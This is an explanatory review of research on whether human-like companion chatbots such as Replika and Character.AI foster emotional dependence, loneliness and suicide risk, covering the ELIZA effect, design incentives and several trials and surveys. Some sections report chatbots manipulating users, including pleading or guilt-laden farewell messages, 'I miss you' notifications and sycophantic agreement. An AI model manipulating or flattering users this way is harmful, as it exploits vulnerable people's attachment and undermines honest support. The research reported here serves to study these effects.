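# Companion chatbot design, emotional dependence and suicide risk

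## How companion chatbots are designed, and why the design might raise suicide risk

A companion chatbot is one designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The two best known are Replika, which gives each user a single companion, and Character.AI, where users can talk with many invented characters. Both run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to reply fluently to almost anything a person types. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys research on AI for governments, reports that some companion services have tens of millions of users.

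Critics say that a chatbot designed to act like a friend or lover makes vulnerable people dependent on it, draws them away from other people and so raises their risk of suicide. Bereaved families have sued Character.AI on roughly these grounds, and Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for children, wants minors to stay off such products. The critics' argument includes several claims about software and psychology, and some could be true even if others are false.

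A chatbot can become a companion even if it isn't sold as one, as ChatGPT has for some users. People mostly use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for writing, coding and looking things up. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support usually enters these conversations unplanned. For example, someone asking for help with a tense email may complain about the colleague, get a warm reply, and start with the complaint next time. By the companies' own reports, emotional support features in about 3% of the enormous number of exchanges people have with ChatGPT and Claude. *Counterfeit Companionship*, Claypool's 2026 report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, recounts that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many attached users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying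 customers.

### The ELIZA effect and the part loneliness plays

People attributed minds to software long before software could write well. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built a program that imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) showed that a few simple steps were enough to do this. The program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template for that keyword, and put the leftover words into a stock reply. For example, "I am very unhappy these days" matches the template "I am" followed by any words. The program could put those words after "How long have you been", and the user would read what looked like a concerned question. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something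 the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can profess ignorance without seeming ignorant. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight he attributes to the other party. Some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the illusion held, but it may be weaker evidence than that, since a person can want privacy for what she types without believing that the machine understands it.

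The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding and feeling into a program's text. It is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish anthropomorphism by the user from human-like design by the company. They also explain that language models strengthen the effect because, until recently, only people produced long, varied and fitting conversation, which made it decent evidence of a mind. ELIZA's replies stopped being convincing as soon as a user stepped out of the patient's role, whereas a modern model can keep up the impression of a mind for months. Knowing that it is a program may not dispel that impression.

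The standard theory of when people anthropomorphise comes from three psychologists, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. They name three influences:

- how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, and how well it fits the thing in question;
- the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do;
- the desire for social contact.

Companion chatbots score high on all of these. They have names and write in the first person, their replies are hard to predict, and many of their users want company. The theory implies that lonely people will anthropomorphise more. Loneliness here means feeling a lack of connection, which is different from isolation, or having little contact with people.

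Critics like the theory that loneliness makes people more likely to humanise things, because it would mean that the people with the least company are also the most likely to see a chatbot as a person. The evidence is weaker than these critics tend to admit. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported three studies in which lonely people, including some whom the experimenters had made to feel lonely, were more likely to humanise gadgets and animals or to believe in God. Bad mood alone did not seem to explain the result. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, a replication with 178 people, found the link again, and found that thinking about a close, supportive relationship weakened the tendency. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif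 and colleagues, 2024) tested 885 Americans and found weak or no support for the link. It measured only existing loneliness, so it doesn't contradict the experiments that induced loneliness. All these studies concerned things like pets and alarm clocks. A chatbot supplies so many human cues that people may see it as a person even if they aren't lonely.

### The design features and what pays for them

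Researchers use the term "relationship-seeking behaviour" for things a chatbot does to build a bond with a user, such as claiming feelings, disclosing "personal" details and showing concern. In companion products, this behaviour depends on a few features, most of which also have an innocent use.

The most basic design feature is a persistent persona, which lets the user talk to the same character every day. Replika users name their companion and choose its looks. Character.AI users write the characters themselves, specifying a name, a personality and guidelines for behaviour, and can make them available to everyone else. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists among these characters. Much of this use is entertainment, closer to interactive fiction than to friendship,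 but the same researchers find that companionship often grows out of it. Because users rather than the company write most of the characters, a jealous or gloomy one can reach strangers exactly as its author wrote it.

Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, so users don't have to explain themselves again. Hardly anyone would object to this in a work assistant. In an emotional conversation, it also suggests that somebody has been paying attention, and Shi and colleagues think this speeds up attachment so much that regulators should cap memory in such conversations. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) lists references to a shared past, along with phrases like "I remember", among the cues that make people perceive a chatbot as having intentions.

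Replika charges for some kinds of relationship. The free version offers a friend, while a subscription has unlocked other settings, such as partner, spouse, sibling and mentor, along with romantic role-play. In February 2023 the company abruptly removed erotic role-play, then restored it some weeks later for people who had joined before the change. A business decision can therefore change a user's lover overnight, a risk that human relationships don't carry in quite that form. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also charged for intimacy, giving paying subscribers a sexualised animated companion that calls the user "my favorite person" in its opening lines.

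Romance and friendship both need the other party to care, so companion chatbots claim to care. Replika's website introduces "the AI companion who cares", and Character.AI once used the slogan "AI that feels alive" and an advertisement that showed its characters as real people working in an office. Weizenbaum came to dislike such pretence intensely. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes his worry that a machine's feigned sympathy makes an encounter alienating when it could have changed both sides. A chatbot that claims to have needs can also make its user feel responsible for it, as some Replika users have described.

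Constant agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to but less likely to challenge a bad idea. Shi and colleagues blame the commercial pressure to keep people talking. Claypool also reports an explanation from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which the sycophancy is unintended. Developers tune their models on human ratings, and because raters like hearing that they are right, the models learn to agree. The same tendency has appeared in models before that tuning, so some of it may come from the training text. Companies can reduce sycophancy whatever its cause, as OpenAI did after complaints about ChatGPT.

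Finally, some companions message users first. Claypool describes notifications telling inactive users that the companion is lonely and misses them, and a Harvard study of farewell messages found that companions sent pleading messages to users who tried to leave. Taking the initiative also seems to affect how users see a companion. Yun and colleagues built a companion called "Day", gave it hidden goals for each conversation, and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. When it kept pressing a topic, participants credited it with more intention, and some felt pushed. One concluded that it had "a mind of its own". When the researchers later revealed the hidden strategies, some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't show how common these reactions are.

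Claypool argues that companies have every reason to build such features, because the market rewards them for how many users they have, how long those users stay and how much personal information they give away. He reports that Character.AI users spend up to 93 minutes a day on the service on average, 18 minutes more than on TikTok. He also quotes Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the company, calling the world's billions of lonely people "a very, very cool problem". The incentive also depends on how a company makes money. Under a flat subscription, every extra message uses computing power the company has to pay for and brings in no extra revenue, so the company profits when users renew. Minutes of use matter more to a company that sells advertising or has to impress investors. Both kinds of company have reason to encourage attachment, since people rarely cancel a subscription to a companion they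 would miss.

The company behind Replika found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, divorce or the loss of a job, according to a Harvard business case summarised by Claypool. The company considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it, partly because its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, feared what would follow if such a user came to harm.

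### The argument in four links

Put in order, the critics' case runs like this:

1. Human-like design increases attachment.
2. Attachment becomes emotional dependence, meaning that users feel they need the chatbot and are distressed when separated from it.
3. Dependence leads to social displacement, in which time with the chatbot takes the place of time with people, and this deepens loneliness.
4. Isolation raises the risk of suicide.

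The argument could still matter even if each link failed for most people. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links held for half of the users for whom the previous links held. The whole chain would then hold for one user in sixteen, which could be more than a million people on a service with tens of millions of users.

Shi and colleagues propose that path dependence, where earlier choices steer later ones, explains the middle links in this chain. A good experience of support from a chatbot raises a person's opinion of what chatbots can do, so the person turns to one sooner the next time. Friends seem worse by comparison because they can be asleep, busy or distracted when needed, and confiding in them risks embarrassment. As the habit grows, going back to them feels harder. A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI is the main test of this idea. Claypool adds that if loneliness exists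 to drive people towards company, a chatbot that soothes it removes that drive while leaving them just as isolated.

The last link draws mainly on the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005. According to *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour*, a desire for suicide arises when thwarted belonging, the unmet need to be connected to others, combines with perceived burdensomeness, the conviction that one is a burden on them. To act on this desire, a person must also have acquired capability, a lowered fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain, which the theory traces to painful and frightening experiences such as childhood maltreatment. The theory uses this requirement to explain why most people with suicidal ideation, thoughts of ending one's life, never act on them. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*,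 a review of research on teenagers, describes a further factor, hopelessness about thwarted belonging and perceived burdensomeness ever changing.

The theory is influential but only partly confirmed. *Interpersonal theory of suicide* followed 308 psychiatric in-patients for a year after they were admitted for severe suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Perceived burdensomeness alone predicted who would attempt suicide (odds ratio 2.34, 95% confidence interval 1.59 to 3.58), though only moderately well, while the combination of all three factors did not. A patient who went on to attempt suicide would have a higher burdensomeness score than one who did not in about 73 of 100 such comparisons. Because these patients were already severely ill, the study provides little evidence about how suicidal thoughts begin in someone who is merely lonely. The review found that nobody had tested the whole model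 in teenagers, the group critics worry about most.

That leaves the fourth link weaker than it sounds. The critics' argument depends on belonging, but the best-supported factor in the in-patient study was burdensomeness. People who confide in a chatbot to avoid troubling their friends may feel like less of a burden, or they may feel like more of one because they never hear a friend say otherwise. The argument also switches from loneliness in its third link to isolation in its fourth. *How Is the Presence of Company Related to Thwarted Belongingness* describes thwarted belonging as showing in feelings of exclusion and alienation. If it is a feeling, the number of hours someone spends alone doesn't measure it.

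### A rival account, and the case for companionship

On the rival account, an unsafe answer at a bad moment does the harm, and dependence might be dangerous mainly because it leads the user to give that answer more weight. Weizenbaum warned in 1966 that people who have the illusion that a program understands them can easily come to think its judgement deserves to be believed. Bengio and colleagues review research on automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over contrary evidence. In one experiment with 2,784 people, those who had warmer attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. The participants were labelling data, which is very different from talking to a chatbot in a suicidal crisis, but dependent users presumably have warmer attitudes to AI than most people.

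Dependent users also have long conversations, where safeguards work worst. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

If the four-link account is right, a chatbot could do harm by slowly replacing contact with other people, even if it never said anything objectionable, and the remedy would be less human-like design or less use. If the rival account is right, the harm should be visible in particular conversations, general assistants should be about as dangerous as romantic companions, and better answers in a crisis would prevent much of the harm. Both accounts could be true of the same person.

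Companion chatbots might also protect people. They are available at any hour, and users find them non-judgemental and tell them things they would hide from anyone else. Zhang and colleagues describe the social compensation hypothesis, according to which people with few human ties get from chatbots some of what they lack elsewhere. If someone has nobody to call, the chatbot isn't replacing human contact. The interpersonal theory can support this view too, because if thwarted belonging is a feeling, software that makes a person feel heard might relieve it, at least for a while. Claypool concedes that studies have found short-term relief from loneliness, and that a few students in a survey credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts. He replies that relief over a week is weak evidence about the effects over a year, and that rare harms can be fatal. That seems a fair reply to anyone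 who recommends companion chatbots as a treatment for loneliness, but it doesn't show that they make loneliness worse.

Most of the dispute is about the difference between a risk factor and a cause. A risk factor precedes an outcome and is associated with a higher chance of it, whether or not it causes it. Grey hair, for example, is a risk factor for death but doesn't cause it. Heavy chatbot use could be a risk factor for suicide just because people in distress turn to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use, and they found no clear evidence, as of February 2026, that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. They also noted a lack of systematic studies, so their findings don't show that chatbots are safe.

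The usual way to separate the two is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the conditions. Suicide is too rare for such trials to measure effects on it. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so researchers would expect roughly 0.01 deaths in a four-week trial of 1,000 typical adults. Trials can measure attachment, dependence, loneliness and time spent with other people. These outcomes cover the first three links, but the fourth requires other kinds of evidence.

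## Randomised experiments on human-like chatbots, attachment and loneliness

Several teams have run randomised trials of human-like chatbots, lasting from fifteen minutes to four weeks. The trials give fairly good support to critics' claim that people become more attached to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. They give much less support to the claim that this attachment makes people lonelier.

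### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2025) found that none of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to any outcome. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

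The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was warmer and more expressive. They also assigned each person one of three types of conversation: a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for; a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology; or whatever they liked. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types gave nine groups. The four outcomes were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive use with harmful consequences.

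Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how using one compares with not using one. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that made headlines in March 2025 reported effects of both voice and topic. People assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. These estimates compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, which partly undoes the random assignment because the assigned format affected how long people used it. The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day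 on average, against 4.4 for text, so people who typed for six minutes were unusually keen text users being compared with ordinary users of the engaging voice. The revised null result is safer to rely on. It counts against the simple view that a more human-sounding chatbot makes people more dependent, although all nine groups used the same fluent model, and for only about five minutes a day.

Nobody assigned the heavier users to use the chatbot more, so their loneliness may have caused the use. Critics of the trial give the example of a man who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot heavily and finishes at 22. He would still be lonelier than most participants, so his heavy use would seem to go with loneliness even though he had improved a lot.

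The example doesn't work, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. In effect, they compared each person with others who started equally lonely. Someone who started at 32 would typically finish at about 30, based on the figures in the March version. A heavy user who finished at 22 would therefore count as evidence in favour of heavy use.

Adjustment doesn't fully remove the problem, though. Questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly, so of two people with the same score, the one who is really lonelier may use the chatbot more. A break-up in the second week could also increase both loneliness and use. The critics have a stronger case when they call the effects tiny. In the March version, the coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence, too small to matter much to a typical user even if they were causal.

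### Turning the warmth up and down

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, manipulated relationship-seeking behaviour much more directly. They wanted to vary it the way a drug trial varies a dose.

They did this with a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through the model's layers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model towards some behaviour. To make theirs, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm, personal reply with a formal, distant one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made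 the distant ones more probable. If h stands for the original activations and v for the vector, the steered model continues from:

h + λv

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers used steering instead of a written instruction to be friendly because users could have told the model to stop following the instruction. When simulated users asked for a change of manner partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models barely changed.

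The team ran two trials with British adults. In the main one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a steered version of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. In each trial, the team randomly assigned people to one of five doses of steering, to conversations about either emotional matters or British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

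Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can want something more while enjoying it less. Something like a mild version of this happened in the main trial. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Separation distress, measured by asking people how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, rose by about 2 points a week overall and faster at higher doses. Averaged over the month, it was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. People given those models also felt better understood, though this feeling declined over the month, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

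Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness at an ending. The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern describes how someone's ratings changed and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

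Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (λ = 0.5), and people liked the full dose less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found an upward trend, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore be approaching the level of warmth that people find most attractive, even though nobody designed them as companions.

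After four weeks, relationship-seeking AI had no discernible benefit or harm for psychosocial health. The difference in social health, a score built mainly from loneliness and social connectedness, was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), and the difference in emotional health was zero (−0.05 to 0.05). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects. This is a problem for the four-link argument, because the design increased attachment, but a month of greater attachment did not make people measurably lonelier.

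People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy debates helped and the emotional conversations had no effect, but participants weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

Giving the model memory had mostly null effects, although participants clearly noticed it, rating the model's recall of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend and AI in general seem slightly more conscious. These results give little support to Shi and colleagues' proposal to cap memory in emotional conversations, though a month may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

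Steering the model towards relationships made it much more sycophantic as well as warmer. In the team's tests, sycophancy scores rose from 37% to 89% between settings slightly more extreme than those in the trials. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the model agreeing with users. The two accounts of how chatbots do harm, through dependence and through unsafe answers, may also be harder to separate than they seem, because a model that companies make warmer may become less likely to contradict a user in a crisis.

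### Pleading farewells and the appeal of a warm style

Other experiments have looked at single design choices. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first had a language model chat with six companion apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 31% for Replika and 27% for Character.AI. The sixth app, Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness companion, never used it. The manipulative replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

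The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. When the chatbot said a polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 and stayed for just over a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of this increase, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other manipulative replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra messages. Of the five manipulative replies, the neediest, in which the chatbot said it existed solely for the user and begged them not to leave, kept people for the shortest time, about 42 seconds. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

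These results show that companion apps use manipulative tactics that work for a minute or two on people with no prior relationship with the chatbot, but not that the tactics create dependence. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, predicts that pleading will work better on people who are already attached, because they will feel responsible for the chatbot as well as comforted by it. This prediction is plausible but still needs testing.

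In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two versions of a chat about a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In the first, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the second, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the first version and 14% the second, compared with 53% and 29% of parents. The adolescents also rated the first chatbot as more human-like, more trustworthy and emotionally closer, but not significantly more helpful.

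The adolescents who preferred the warm style had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Kim and colleagues describe them as socially and emotionally vulnerable, which may be too strong. The reference population averages 50 on the anxiety scale. The adolescents who preferred the warm style scored 51, so they were about as anxious as other young people, while those who preferred the plain style scored 45 and were less anxious than average. Nobody in the study used either chatbot, so it measures first impressions rather than dependence.

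### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The companies' claim that companions make people less lonely has some experimental support, mostly over short periods. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 34 to 27 points out of 100 after the chatbot and from 38 to 31 after the human conversation. It didn't change significantly after YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, which left only 54 in the chatbot group. The results held when they included those people.

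In a week-long trial by the same team, people were less lonely after each day's session with a companion chatbot. De Freitas's later review calls this relief acute, because it didn't accumulate over the week. The team's other experiments suggest that the relief comes mainly from feeling heard. The control group in the week-long trial only filled in a survey that took a minute or two, so part of the benefit could have come from spending a quarter of an hour on any pleasant activity.

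Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a brief journal entry each day. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept a journal.

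The chatbot, Sam, failed even though it showed more empathy than the human partners did and students' negative moods eased right after texting it, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). But students offered Sam much less empathy than they offered each other, and Li and colleagues suspect that giving support matters as well as getting it. A fellow student can also become a friend, and a third of the human group swapped contact details at the end. The comparison slightly favoured the humans, since the paired students had met briefly beforehand. Most participants also weren't very lonely at the start, which limits how far the results apply to people who are.

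Only one of these longer trials used a leading companion product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups didn't differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Participants with poorer mental health, lower self-esteem or more loneliness didn't report bigger effects on their social lives than the others. Among those who answered a survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing for at least a few days, while only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting.

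That last result counts against the idea that companion chatbots make everyone who tries them dependent. But these participants were doing a paid task, whereas ordinary users choose Replika because they want a companion. The trial was also too small to detect modest effects. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group, so it would usually miss a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation.

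In the same trial, loneliness at the start didn't predict how human Replika seemed (a correlation of 0.03), but wanting company at that moment did (0.40). Someone can be lonely and have given up on company, so the two measures may identify different people. The result complicates the theory that lonely people are the most likely to see a chatbot as a person. People who saw Replika as more human also thought it had helped their relationships more, although their scores on a separate measure of social health were no better.

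### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied people who stopped using chatbots, whereas the trials so far gave people one to use. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

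Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the comparison group. This effect is small and means the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. The two-week group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered the follow-up. Emotional state and broader well-being didn't change.

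This is the best experimental evidence for social displacement, but most participants weren't using ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. If that explains the result, a chatbot can reduce contact with other people simply by being useful. Critics would then be right about displacement but wrong to blame it mainly on companion design, and removing a chatbot's flirtation or claims to have feelings would not prevent it.

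The trial doesn't rule out harm from companion design either. ChatGPT is fairly warm itself, and participants who gave it up lost both its warmth and its usefulness. People who use a chatbot as a partner might gain more from a break, or they might miss it badly. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, against 74% in the one-day group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from the break, but people who spent more time on ChatGPT each day didn't. This fits a slow change of habits better than harm that grows with every minute of use.

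Kirk and colleagues found no difference in loneliness between users of warm and cold chatbots, so how much people rely on AI may matter more for loneliness than how friendly it is.

### What no trial has measured

None of these trials measured suicidal ideation, suicide attempts or deaths as an outcome. Kirk and colleagues came closest, with a short questionnaire on depression and anxiety. An average over a general sample could also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot badly harmed one user in a thousand, we would expect one such case in a trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 of its 2,000 participants, and that case would hardly change the average.

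The trials also did not reproduce the heavy use that worries critics most. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 28 minutes a day, while Character.AI users reportedly average up to 93. Researchers who suspect that a chatbot causes harm can't ethically assign suicidal people to use it for hours a day. They could instead offer heavy users of companion chatbots help cutting down and track their suicidal ideation, which is far more common than suicide. Even that would need clinical support, because stopping suddenly might be dangerous for someone who depends on the chatbot.

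## Surveys and usage data from people who use companion chatbots

Surveys and usage data cover people the trials mostly missed, including those who choose a chatbot for company, use it heavily for months or have thoughts of suicide. They suggest that a small minority of users account for much of the emotional use, and that people who rely heavily on chatbots tend to be worse off. They don't show whether these people were already worse off before they came to rely on chatbots. Researchers don't yet seem to have followed users of companion chatbots to see whether they become more likely to attempt suicide.

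### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Alongside the four-week trial with MIT, OpenAI studied how its own users talk to ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, so that nobody had to read them. The model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, starting with five broad ones, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. It answered narrower ones, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name, only if the answer to a related broad question was yes.

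Reports of the study's size differ, probably because they count different things. The full paper by Phang and colleagues gives over 3 million conversations, but MIT's listing of it gives over 4 million. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, gives "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That figure probably comes from the about 36 million classifications that Phang and colleagues made, or roughly 12 per conversation.

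The researchers looked most closely at heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They counted anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day as a heavy user. Of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional involvement. A typical sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

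These 6,000 people were among the heaviest voice users, so the result doesn't show that a tenth of all ChatGPT users are emotionally involved with it. The study also provides little evidence about people who type to ChatGPT for hours.

Phang and colleagues tracked the heavy users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, signs of emotional involvement mostly stayed level or became less common, but they became more common for a minority. This counts against the idea that such involvement usually deepens with use. But people joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so some may already have been at a peak.

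OpenAI also received 4,076 responses to a survey of heavy voice users and a random sample of other voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but most people in both groups did neither. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend sought support and expressed affection in more of their conversations, so the automated method's results agreed to some extent with what users reported. The survey appeared as an optional pop-up, and people who ignored it may have felt differently.

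Usage data can be misleading about cause and effect. In everyday use, most emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when the MIT trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear increase in these signs. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, people who are already lonely or suicidal may choose companion chatbots.

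### A year of Character.AI use

The longest study of a leading companion product, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to confide in them more and use them more for companionship a year later. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits Shi and colleagues' idea that people can drift into emotional use. But 108 of the original 439 had stopped using chatbots, so the drift is far from inevitable.

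Zhang and colleagues found that sustained use went with lower well-being, and they attribute this mainly to less time with other people. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. At the second survey, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through time with people:

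0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

After the researchers accounted for time spent with people, more intense users still had lower well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, so less time with people explains only about a quarter of the link. The researchers treat the link as fully explained, perhaps because the remaining 0.06 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074).

A bigger problem is that the study measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who became depressed a month before that survey might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had caused the depression. The first survey also didn't ask about time with people, so the study can't show that anyone's time with people fell.

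Checking whether use at the start predicts well-being a year later is the better test. For intensity of use, the total link was very small, at about −0.06 standard deviations. This combines a direct link of −0.03, which was not significant, and an indirect link of −0.03 through continued use.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, nearly all because they had left the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start, and had been less happy, than those who dropped out. The study overstates the harm if the missing heavy users were mostly doing well, and understates it if they were mostly doing badly. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but no correction can establish what happened to people who weren't surveyed again.

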